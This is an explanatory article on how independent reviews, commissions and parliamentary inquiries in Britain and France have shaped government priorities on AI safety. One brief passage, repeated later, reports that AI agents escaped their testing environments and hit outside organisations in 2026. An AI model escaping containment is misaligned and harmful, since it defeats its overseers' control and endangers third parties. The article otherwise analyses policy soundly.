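# How independent reviews of national AI policy shape government priorities on AI safety

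## What is an independent review of AI policy?

An independent review of AI policy is an examination of a government's approach to artificial intelligence by people outside the responsible department, ending in published findings or recommendations. Governments have long asked outsiders to review awkward subjects such as pensions, airports and tuition fees, and over the past decade they have begun to do the same with AI. Ministers decide whether to act on the recommendations, since the reviewers cannot spend public money, change the law or reassign officials.

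*Reviewing reviews* (Paxton and Rutter, 2025), a study for the British think tank the Institute for Government, found no widely agreed criteria for what makes a review independent. Its working definition is a review led by an external figure at arm's length from government, where both the commissioning and the report are public. Internal reviews don't meet this definition because officials run them and often keep the findings private. Public inquiries are also different, because ministers usually set them up to investigate particular events after something has gone wrong.

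### Forms of review

The simplest arrangement is for a minister to ask a single adviser for a report. In 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, asked the technology investor Matt Clifford for what became the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). A government can also appoint a task force of experts, as Canada's did in autumn 2025 when it wanted advice on a new national AI strategy. Both are commissioned reviews, which means that ministers ask for them, choose who carries them out and set the terms of reference, the written remit that lists the questions to answer.

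Commissions are more formal, and some are created by statute. The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence by law in 2018, and it closed after delivering its final report in 2021. Australia's Productivity Commission, by contrast, is a permanent body that studies a series of economic questions, including AI. Britain's closest equivalent is the royal commission, a panel of typically 10 to 16 people, but according to Paxton and Rutter, the last one finished in 2000.

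In a parliamentary committee inquiry, legislators choose the subject themselves and question ministers and witnesses in public. Most committee members are not specialists, so an inquiry depends a good deal on which witnesses they call. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* covers one such inquiry, which ended in November 2026 with a call for new legislation. The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records three ministers answering questions at a July hearing. The House of Commons ordered the transcript's publication the same day.

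A committee that is independent of ministers does not necessarily favour caution. UKAuthority's *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI* reports that in 2024 a House of Lords committee found British policy had become too narrowly focused on safety and was neglecting AI's opportunities.

### The parts of independence

A review can be independent in some respects and not in others. The remit probably matters most, since a reviewer whom a minister has asked how to spread AI through the economy will mostly write about that. Paxton and Rutter found that the department typically sets the terms of reference, though some lead reviewers have a say. The remit can also change during a review. In the mid-2000s, Britain's Pensions Commission gathered its evidence, told the government that it had asked the wrong question, and got permission to widen its scope. A parliamentary committee has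 more room from the start, because it picks its own questions within a broad field assigned by the House of Commons. For the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), that field was the spending, administration and policy of one department.

Ministers can shape a review's conclusions through their choice of leader as well as through the remit, and the choice of leader is less visible. When Gordon Brown, as chancellor, wanted a review of health spending that would support a tax rise he already intended, he chose Derek Wanless over Adair Turner, who wished to ask more fundamental questions about the health service. A minister who chooses that carefully has little need to interfere with the text. Paxton and Rutter also examined the careers of the people who led a sample of British reviews between 2010 and 2024. Of 64 leaders, 15 came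 mainly from politics, 11 from law and 9 from business; one was an engineer. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative, but it suggests that leaders have seldom been chosen for technical training.

A review's independence also depends on who writes and publishes it. A reviewer usually relies on a secretariat of civil servants, and a department that wants to hamper a review can send it weak staff. Officials often control publication too. The government's website labels the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* an "Independent report", and Clifford writes in it in the first person about his own judgement. But it opens with a foreword by Kyle, who also presented it to Parliament, and the Crown owns the copyright.

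The government rarely has to respond to a commissioned review unless the terms of reference require a government response, a published document in which ministers say which recommendations they accept. Josh MacAlister's 2022 review of children's social care was one of the few with such a requirement. By convention, ministers reply to British parliamentary committees within about two months.

| Form | Who sets the remit | Who appoints the members | Who drafts | Who publishes | Must the government reply? |
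|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single commissioned adviser | Minister | Minister | Adviser, with civil servants | Usually the government | Rarely |
| Expert task force | Minister | Minister | Members, or officials who summarise their advice | Usually the government | Rarely |
| Standing or statutory commission | Legislature by statute, or minister by referral | Ministers or legislators, depending on the statute | Commissioners and their staff | Commission or government | Depends on the statute |
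| Parliamentary committee inquiry | Committee, within the field its House assigns | Parliament | Committee members and staff | Parliament | By convention, in Britain |

The parliamentary committee is formally the most independent of these, but not necessarily the most influential. A minister who has commissioned a report has at least shown some interest in the subject, whereas a committee's report may go to a minister who never wanted it. Some of the reviewers whom Paxton and Rutter describe tested their recommendations on the government as they worked, to improve the odds of acceptance, while others thought that this compromised them.

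### Reports and panels that resemble reviews

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the best-known expert document on AI risk, assesses what general-purpose AI can do, what dangers it brings and how people might manage them. It is not a review in this sense because, by design, it makes no specific policy recommendations. Over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The British government commissioned the report, and its secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, a state body (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). However, the writers had full discretion over the content, so the independence of its drafting compares well with that of many reviews.

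Researchers can trace a review's influence by checking whether ministers accepted a recommendation and then looking for the money or the law to implement it. They can't trace a scientific assessment's influence this way, but it may still change what ministers believe. Bengio and colleagues want such an assessment to help with what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

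Standing advisory panels also differ from reviews in that they give advice continuously, much of it to working teams. Britain's Government Digital Service, which runs the state's online services, has a Responsible AI Advisory Panel that first met in March 2026. In *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, its chair, Tennison (2026), describes a pilot that advises individual projects, ministers and the service's own AI team. Two of its early subjects were a voice tool for public services and AI tutoring for pupils. She states that the panel is "not a governance body" and cannot vouch for whether public bodies are using AI responsibly. The panel plans a final independent report at the end of its first term, which would bring it closer to a review, though one about the use of AI in public services.

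A body's name is a poor guide to whether it is an independent review. The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which the British government launched in July 2026, is a unit inside government for driving AI strategy (Tech.eu, *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches*, 2026), and it does not conduct reviews.

### Frontier AI safety and the rest of the agenda

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and frontier AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from them. Such harms include help with cyber or biological attacks and loss of human control, in which a system acts outside anyone's effective direction. By the summer of 2026, concern about these harms no longer rested only on forecasts. According to ITPro's *Reports*, OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped their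 testing environments and hit outside organisations.

The scope of a review is partly a choice. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition was narrowed to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability, but it kept a chapter on the labour market.

A minister responsible for AI has to consider frontier safety alongside several other concerns, of which economic growth tends to be the largest. Clifford wrote that AI could be the British government's "single biggest lever" for delivering its programme, especially economic growth. The usual route to that growth is adoption, the spread of AI use through firms and public services, which has its own targets and budgets. Competition between states adds similar pressure. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee opened another hearing by describing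 a global race to build and control the most advanced systems, with the United States and China in front.

Sovereignty concerns how much a country depends on others for AI. A country that rents its models and computing power from abroad can lose them if a foreign government or company cuts off access. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* describes French and German officials who want Europe to rely as little as possible on Silicon Valley, partly because Washington has shown it is willing to cut off foreign access to the best models. Money for sovereignty goes into data centres and domestic companies, and some of it could also support safety research, though it doesn't have to.

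Present harms are the damage that AI systems already do, most of which does not require frontier capabilities. They include discriminatory decisions, loss of privacy and deepfakes, which are fabricated images, video or audio of real people. The British parliamentary committee on human rights focused its September 2026 report mainly on discrimination and privacy, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, but it also made proposals on the development of very powerful systems. People who worry about present harms and people who worry about frontier AI often want the same new regulator but disagree about what it should do first.

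In a July 2026 post, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, named jobs and the pace of change as public worries. He also promised reindustrialisation, stronger national security and better public services. ITPro quotes the post in *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*.

### AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the UK AI Security Institute in 2025. Companies give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, and its staff assess what the models can do, what risks they pose and whether their safeguards work. Australia has an institute that also works on a voluntary basis. Unlike a review, an institute is part of the state and keeps working after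 it reports, so it has its own continuing influence on ministers.

The British institute is legally weak. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* states that developers deal with it voluntarily and that it "has no statutory power". It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, nor can it stop a release. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the institute emphasised in 2024 that it would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions.

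In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first submitting it to the institute. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he conceded that a country reliant on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

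### What counts as a priority

A priority has to mean something a government gives up other options to pursue, because ministers can endorse every item on the agenda at once. For example, Narayan told a UK parliamentary committee that he wanted Britain at the front in capturing AI's opportunities, and that this would happen only if people adopted the technology with trust. Few people would object to that, but they couldn't tell from it where the government would spend its next £50 million. Five signs of a priority are reasonably easy to observe: money, law, staff, place in government and ministers' time.

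The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year, according to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*. The column also mentions a £240 million award in 2025, presumably to cover several years. The institute's American counterpart in the Commerce Department gets $10 million, about one-eighth as much, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

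Law is slower to make and harder to undo, so it is stronger evidence of a government's priorities. Binding rules are legal duties on AI developers that a public authority can enforce. A minister's statement that he would consider such rules is still only words. For example, Narayan said in August 2026 that he would look at compulsory testing if circumstances changed.

Staff numbers can show things that a budget doesn't, since technical people are scarce and many take a pay cut to work for the state. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre had no permanent leader in November 2026. Its director had held the job for only days in April before losing it, and the replacement resigned within months.

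Where these bodies sit in government is harder to interpret. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, moved responsibility for the institute into the office that serves him and the Cabinet, and gave the AI minister a seat at Cabinet meetings. The same reorganisation set up the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to promote growth and adoption, so it raised the status of AI as a whole, and it is hard to tell how much it raised that of safety. Closeness to power also carries risks. Officials have asked staff at the American centre to report informally to the White House. The Associated Press found critics who feared this would put political pressure on the centre's findings, and others who hoped it would bring more prominence and perhaps more funding.

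Ministers' time is the scarcest of the five and the hardest to measure from outside. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that in late 2026 Burnham told senior MPs he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. Committees are quick to set up, so how often this one meets and what it decides will be better evidence than its creation.

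## How does a review reach its recommendations, and how do governments answer them?

A review lets a minister show interest in AI without spending much time on it, because other people do most of the work. Reviews go through much the same stages in most countries. Officials write the terms of reference, and the minister picks the members and gives them a secretariat. The reviewers call for evidence, draft a report and negotiate with the departments it affects. After publication, the government responds and, if it intends to act, funds and carries out the work. Frontier safety can gain or lose priority at every stage, and most stages come before the report is published.

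### Remit and members

A government's reason for commissioning a review usually determines the review's main question. In September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched, France's prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, announced an Artificial Intelligence Commission, according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Whereas the British government was then preparing a November summit on AI risks, Borne's government asked its commission to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution".

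The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) describes a mandate to produce "operational, realistic and ambitious proposals", with no mention of severe risk. The members add that they defined their own programme of work, so they were free to take the subject up. But safety has a firmer place in a review when the remit names it, because the reviewers must then address it and the government has something specific to reply to. Otherwise, whether a review covers safety depends largely on the members' own interest in it.

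The French commission had 15 members, including its co-chairs, the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure. Other members included Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known critic of the idea that AI threatens human survival. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, holds nearly the opposite view. If Bengio had been a member, the commission might have written differently about severe risk, though one member in 15 has limited influence.

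The papers that members receive can also bring frontier AI into a review that has little to do with it. Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare worked for the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) of the first meeting give the commission's purpose as helping to make Great Britain the "fastest and safest place" to regulate medical AI. In December 2025 the commissioners discussed a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that might match human health professionals in many domains. They treated it mainly as a question about deployment. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2025) of that meeting record their agreement that regulation should prepare for such systems now, so that they could be deployed "quickly and safely".

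### Evidence and drafting

The French commission reports that in six months it held 600 hearings and 23 plenary sessions and received 6,917 responses to an online consultation. The main lesson of the consultation was that people wanted training in AI at work, though the members concede that the respondents weren't fully representative. They also cite an Ipsos survey in which 68% of French people favoured a pause in AI development, and compare this with past fears of trains and electricity, some imaginary and others real.

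Frontier safety is at a disadvantage in a call for evidence because few people outside AI companies and state institutes have tested a frontier model, while anyone can tell a commission about their job or their doctor. The evidence also depends on what the reviewers ask. In the British healthcare commission's call for evidence, 73% of 761 respondents doubted that existing rules were enough to ensure safety and performance, as HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, from the trade body techUK, highlights another result, that two-thirds of industry respondents thought the rules restricted innovation. Both groups wanted reform, and a reviewer could quote either figure to introduce a call for it.

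The members then have to agree on a text. In France, they gave "general approval" to a report that represented a "majority consensus". This procedure suits subjects on which experts differ by degree, but it works less well for severe risks, where a few members may think a danger is the most important issue before them while the rest think it's remote. The two groups will probably settle on a call for vigilance, since both can sign it.

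### What the French commission proposed

The report makes 25 recommendations and lists a lead ministry and a cost for each. The plan would cost €27 billion over five years, about 0.3% of public spending.

| Recommendation | Lead | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 13. A European semiconductor industry for AI | Prime Minister's Office, with the economy and research ministries | €7.7 billion |
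| 9. Digital capacity and AI in public services | Ministry of Transformation and the Civil Service | €5.5 billion |
| 12. Investment in digital companies and business transformation | Prime Minister's Office and the economy ministry | €3.6 billion |
| 10. Health data and AI in care | Health ministry | €3 billion |
| 14. Computing power in France and Europe | Prime Minister's Office and the economy ministry | €1 billion |
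| 22. A diplomatic initiative on global AI governance | Foreign, culture and economy ministries | €300 million |
| 24. Evaluation of AI systems | Economy ministry | €15 million |

In a chapter headed "Should we be afraid of AI?" the French Artificial Intelligence Commission answered no, but asked for vigilance. It cited a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and judged that generative AI made it no easier to produce biological and other weapons than an online search did. It saw no sign that AI would permanently favour cybercriminals, provided that defenders could use the same tools. It wrote that existential threats were still hypothetical and could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach".

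It treated the opposing case a little carelessly. The members describe the 2023 statement in which AI experts ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear conflict, but their footnote cites the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Most of their judgements concern the AI of early 2024, and they asked the government to review its measures once or even twice a year. That was sensible, because the passage on cyber attacks looked optimistic after AI agents escaped in 2026.

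Despite its doubts about severe risk, the commission called it "essential" for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and so spot new dangers early. Most safety researchers would agree. But the recommendation that followed was more modest. The later chapter on evaluation is mostly about whether AI products are reliable and meet European rules, for example in medicine or recruitment. In Recommendation 24, the commission proposes an evaluation "ecosystem" that stays close to how people use AI. The €15 million for this is about €1 in every €1,800 of the plan. Testing models is much cheaper than making chips, so the two sums needn't be similar, but €3 million a year is less than a twentieth of the UK AI Security Institute's current budget.

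The commission also opposed putting a single authority, "like a French 'AI Safety Office'", in charge of European AI rules in France. It argued that this would hold back the expertise of regulators in fields such as health and finance. Its boldest safety proposal was a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It wanted governments to found this body at the AI summit France was due to host.

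### What France did next

The commission gave its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. Thirteen days later its co-chairs answered questions from parliament's office for science and technology (OPECST), which recorded the hearing in *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024). OPECST then produced its own study, in which Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin compared France's AI strategy with nearly 20 others. Their 18 recommendations, five of them for the coming summit, gave ministers a second set of advice.

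The commission had wanted a new national strategy by the end of June 2024. That month Macron dissolved the National Assembly, and months of political instability followed. According to the Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, Macron announced the strategy's third phase only in February 2025, at the Paris summit, and the details came over the following months.

The French government's *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) takes up prominent subjects from the commission's plan, with headings on sites for AI infrastructure, talent, public services and the nation's ability to master and use AI. In his foreword, however, the prime minister traces the new urgency to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose model attracted wide attention in January 2025, and insists that France can't let itself fall behind. Foreign competition therefore seems to have created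 much of the pressure to act on the commission's recommendations.

France announced its safety institute, INESIA, at the end of January 2025. It coordinates four existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computing research institute Inria, and is not a separate legal entity. This design fits the commission's preference for spreading expertise across several authorities, and the institute's work fits recommendation 24. But France had joined other governments in May 2024 in promising to cooperate on AI safety science through such institutes, so it might well have set one up without the commission.

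Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, was Macron's special envoy for the Paris summit, which took place on 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. The commission had complained that talk of existential risk dominated the British meeting, and had praised France for stressing AI's benefits as well. The Paris summit did not create a World AI Organization, but its organisers launched Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, which resembles an international fund that the commission had proposed. The final declaration was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it.

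A month later a parliamentary committee questioned Clara Chappaz, the AI minister. Her full title, given in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), placed her under the minister for the economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty, so AI remained an economic portfolio even though France now had a small institution for evaluation.

### Negotiation before publication

Departments often see a review in draft. They correct mistakes and object to proposals that would cost them money or take away their powers. A demand for binding rules on frontier AI can disappear at this point without anyone outside government knowing it existed. But officials who understand the technology can also make a weak proposal workable.

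The British healthcare commission had a formal group for this negotiation. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists a Cross Whitehall Working Group, chaired by MHRA chief executive Lawrence Tallon, which included the health and technology departments, 10 Downing Street and the UK AI Security Institute. According to the report, the MHRA also supplied the secretariat, and one of its non-executive directors, Paul Goldsmith, attended as a commissioner.

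Before there were any recommendations to accept, Tallon promised in the MHRA's launch announcement, *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, that the agency "will act on the recommendations". The government later accepted all of them within weeks, after its own officials had helped to shape them for months. The officials' involvement doesn't make the recommendations bad, but it does mean that the speed of acceptance is weak evidence that outsiders had changed the government's mind.

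### What "accept" means

Governments answer recommendations in a few stock terms. Suppose a review asks a government to give its AI safety institute £20 million in April 2027 to test whether frontier models help people make biological weapons. The replies in the table are invented.

| Answer | Usual meaning | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The government agrees and intends to act | The institute will get £20 million in April 2027 |
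| Accept in principle | It agrees with the aim, but not yet with the method, date or cost | The tests matter, and ministers will consider funding them at the next budget |
| Accept in part | It will do some of what the review asks | The institute will run the tests within its existing budget |
| Note | It has read the recommendation and commits to nothing | The institute already studies biological risks |
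| Reject | It will not do it | Companies should test their own models |

In practice, these terms are used less consistently. In March 2025 the British health department answered 15 recommendations on AI in medical devices from the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert advisory body. HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) describes all of them as accepted, but *DHSC accepts proposals on regulation of AI in medical devices* (Say, 2025) reports that most were accepted.

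In one of the 15 recommendations, the council wanted the law to make manufacturers prove that they had dealt with the risks that their systems might be biased or might work poorly on new groups of patients. The government replied that regulations from 2002 already covered this. A tally of accepted recommendations may well include this one, although the government's answer required nobody to do anything new.

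A government can accept a vague recommendation by pointing to work already under way. This is harder when the recommendation names a responsible minister, a date and a cost, because the finance ministry has to find the money, the minister can expect questions, and anyone can check whether the date has passed. Officials therefore have good reason to ask for vaguer wording during the negotiation.

Some of the healthcare commission's proposals, as summarised in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, would be easy to check. Recommendation 42 includes a route for the MHRA to give developers early written feedback on questions such as how it will classify their device, and developers would know whether they had received it. Under Recommendation 30, health departments would provide guidance on best practice in "AI readiness", which leaves them much more freedom.

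The French recommendations had owners and costs, but they had no separate deadlines and were still imprecise. For example, France could claim to have an evaluation "ecosystem" once a few laboratories offered tests. The government would have found it much harder to accept a recommendation that the economy ministry hire 40 people by a given month to test every new frontier model, but also much harder to forget it after accepting it. Reviewers who want action on frontier safety may do better to make specific proposals, even at the risk of rejection, because a government that rejects one has to state its position in public.

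### Two British answers in 2026

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its 44 recommendations on 10 September. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes proposals for continuous monitoring of AI devices in use, a public way to look up safety problems and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator. Another proposal is staged authorisation, in which a new system would work under close supervision before getting fuller approval.

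The law firm Burges Salmon lists the promises behind the acceptance in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). By December 2026 the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on change control plans, in which manufacturers of adaptive systems define the limits of future changes. By spring 2027 it is to consult on which software counts as a medical device and publish an implementation plan with roles and deadlines. A preliminary version of the implementation plan is due by the end of 2026, according to *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026), a news report drawing on Reuters.

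Other commitments are looser. The agency will "explore" staged authorisation, and the response makes no immediate change to the law, so the stronger enforcement powers will have to wait. The MHRA did immediately open applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its testing programme for medical AI, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). But the government mostly committed to guidance, consultation and a plan.

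The government responded less favourably to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report on AI and copyright. It had once preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. In *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, the committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomes the government's confirmation that it no longer prefers this approach, and points out that ministers had already announced the change in March.

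Keeley also asked ministers to rule out any copyright reform that would reduce developers' incentive to pay for licences, and to require large AI developers by law to be transparent about their training data. Ministers offered instead to develop "best practice" on transparency, but she objected that only a mandatory framework would allow proper enforcement. Advocates of frontier safety likewise disagree with governments over whether companies should submit their models for testing voluntarily or be required to by law.

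The government accepted far more of the healthcare commission's recommendations than of the Lords committee's, but the difference in what changed was smaller. It responded to the healthcare commission by starting a programme of work that may lead to new rules. Its response on copyright confirmed that ministers had moved away from a major change to the law, although the committee deserves only part of the credit because publishers, musicians and other rightsholders had also campaigned against the change. The healthcare commission also had an easier audience, since the agency that had asked for its advice coordinated the government's reply.

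### Funding and delivery

Accepted recommendations still need funding. Burges Salmon's summary describes annual progress reports on the healthcare reforms and a programme board that will meet every quarter, but it mentions no new budget. Jennifer Dixon, a commissioner who runs the Health Foundation, a charity that carried out research for the review, said on publication day that the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI safely. Without them, hospitals would be unable to follow even excellent guidance.

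Frontier safety work is hard to protect at this stage because a finance ministry can trim a testing team without any visible effect for years, whereas a new data centre has investors and a local MP to defend it. Binding rules also need parliamentary time, which ministers can promise and then give to another bill. Safety does have the advantage of being comparatively cheap, since a government can double a testing budget for less than the cost of a modest computing project.

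Few governments go back to an old review and check what became of each recommendation. France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, did so more than seven years after the 2018 AI report by the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani, sorting his recommendations by how far the state had adopted them. It found that the first phase of the strategy, from 2018 to 2022, had launched a real public policy on AI but dealt with only part of what Villani had raised. The British government has published its own count of what it has delivered from the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, but it has an obvious incentive to judge its own progress generously.

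### Members with a stake in AI companies

People who work for AI companies, or own shares in them, may recommend policies that make those companies richer, even when they are being honest. Someone who spends all day trying to build better models may believe that the country's main problem is a shortage of computing power and that warnings about the models are exaggerated.

The French commission is a fair example of the problem. Mistral and Meta had both released models for others to download and adapt, and the commission recommended support for open AI systems. It also proposed a tax credit for research projects that rent computing power in France, which could have helped a company like Mistral. These recommendations could have innocent explanations, since an economist worried about monopoly might favour open models too. The commission also wanted tougher competition policy towards the largest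 technology companies, which was unlikely to benefit Meta. The published report does not show which members argued for what.

The usual reply is that the expertise is scarce outside the AI industry. Training a frontier model costs more than almost any university can afford, so the people who know most about how these systems behave in development tend to work for AI companies or to have recently left them. A panel without them might recommend tests that don't work or rules that are easy to avoid.

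This is a good argument for listening to company experts, but a weaker one for making them members, because they can give evidence and comment on drafts without having a say in the conclusions. State institutes also employ people who have tested frontier models, and the healthcare commission included the UK AI Security Institute in its Whitehall group.

The healthcare commission kept many of the companies out of its core membership, which was mainly doctors, academics and heads of health organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI and Palantir instead sat with others on a Technology Working Group. The separation wasn't complete, since Neil Lawrence, who chaired that group and was also a commissioner, holds a professorship named after DeepMind and is chief scientist at the company Trent AI.

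Industry was pleased with the outcome. After the commission published the findings from its call for evidence, techUK matched six of the 10 key findings to positions in its own submission. This suggests industry influence, but a lobby group has an incentive to tell its members that its lobbying worked, and doctors and patients had asked for some of the same things. Commercial interests can also favour stricter rules. Newton's Tree, a company in the working group, monitors AI systems for the NHS, and its chief executive called the emphasis "exactly right" when the commission recommended continuous monitoring. Companies that sell model testing could have a similar interest in the recommendations of a frontier safety review.

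Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers take it into account, though the conflict remains. The peers who wrote the copyright report had to register their financial interests and declare relevant ones, as all members of the House of Lords must. The two commissions disclosed less. The French government appointed its experts "in a personal capacity", so they didn't speak for their employers, but they still had the same salaries and shares. Their report lists them by name, without their employers or a declaration of interests.

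The healthcare commission's official page lists its members' main jobs but has no register of interests, and the summary minutes of its October and December 2025 meetings record no declarations of interest. For the commission's working groups, the MHRA named organisations but not individuals. It listed only the main affiliation of anyone who had several, so readers can't tell whether a hospital's representative also advises a company that sells software to that hospital.

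## What did Britain's 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan do to AI safety?

When Matt Clifford began his review in July 2024, Britain already had a state institute that tested frontier models, and the new Labour government had promised binding rules for the companies that build them. Eighteen months later, the institute was well funded but the rules still did not exist. Clifford's plan came out in between, but the timing alone does not show that it caused either outcome.

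### British policy before the review

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose a sector-led approach over a general AI law, according to *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* by the lawyer Heywood (2025). Existing regulators were to apply five broad principles in their own fields. Sunak treated frontier AI separately. In November 2023 he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed to work together on the risks, and leading developers promised to share their most powerful models with governments for testing. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute to do that testing.

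Three months later, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote that "some mandatory measures will ultimately be required" in every country. Ministers made a case for binding requirements on the few organisations that develop highly capable general-purpose systems, but gave no date, saying they would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". They also announced money for AI research and for regulators, on top of the more than £1.5 billion they had committed to public supercomputers in 2023. So Britain was already spending heavily on AI growth before Labour took office.

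Labour promised to legislate faster. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then in opposition, said a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their test data. The party's manifesto pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. In the King's Speech on 17 July, the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws. Many people had expected an AI bill, according to Euronews (2024), but the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. That wording is weaker than the manifesto's, and ministers chose it before Clifford had started work.

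### Clifford's remit and background

On 26 July Kyle, by then technology secretary, announced the review and the frontier legislation in a single statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The bill would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing and cover only a small number of developers. Kyle promised only to consult on the bill "shortly", whereas the growth review had a named leader, a September deadline and a new AI Opportunities Unit in the department to carry out its recommendations.

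In the terms of reference, the government asked Clifford how Britain could build a competitive AI industry, use AI to raise productivity and improve public services, and strengthen the things AI adoption depends on, such as data and infrastructure. The terms don't contain the words "safety" or "risk", although they mention "regulatory reforms". A reviewer could have followed them closely without covering frontier safety.

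Clifford was an unlikely person to do that. According to his website, he had led the design of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the institute, and then run the preparations and negotiations for the Bletchley summit. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) shows that he joined the institute's advisory board on 3 November 2023, the day after his summit job ended, and was still on it in February 2025. Kyle had therefore given a growth review to one of the people who had done the most to build Britain's safety policy. A critic quoted by Kobie, in *Who is Matt Clifford?*, found it "puzzling" that he could go from running the summit to more or less writing the government's AI strategy.

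Clifford also had a lot of money in technology companies. He co-founded and ran Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in start-ups, and DSIT's register lists 40 direct shareholdings, including one in a company that sells computing power. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* used a fuller list, obtained through a freedom of information request, that showed Entrepreneur First had stakes in 449 technology companies. Start-ups stood to gain from several of his proposals, including public investment and easier government contracts.

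DSIT imposed detailed restrictions on Clifford for his next job, as the prime minister's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser, which he began on the day the plan came out. The department barred him from making new AI investments and told him to try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company, which he did. For the review itself, the terms of reference provided only for officials to help him identify and address conflicts of interest.

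It is less clear how these investments would have affected his view of frontier safety, because few start-ups train models large enough to fall under a bill aimed at a handful of developers. Kobie reports that the film director Beeban Kidron accused ministers of listening only to people who would profit, but her complaint was about copyright, where AI companies of every size had something to gain.

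According to DSIT's register, Clifford was lead reviewer from 22 July to 3 September 2024. The plan appeared on 13 January 2025. Its footnotes cite web pages accessed in October and December, so work on the text evidently continued long after his formal role ended, and the government had months to prepare its response.

### What the plan recommended

Clifford set three goals for Britain: to invest in the foundations of AI, such as computing power and talent; to push public services and private firms to adopt it; and to become "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier.

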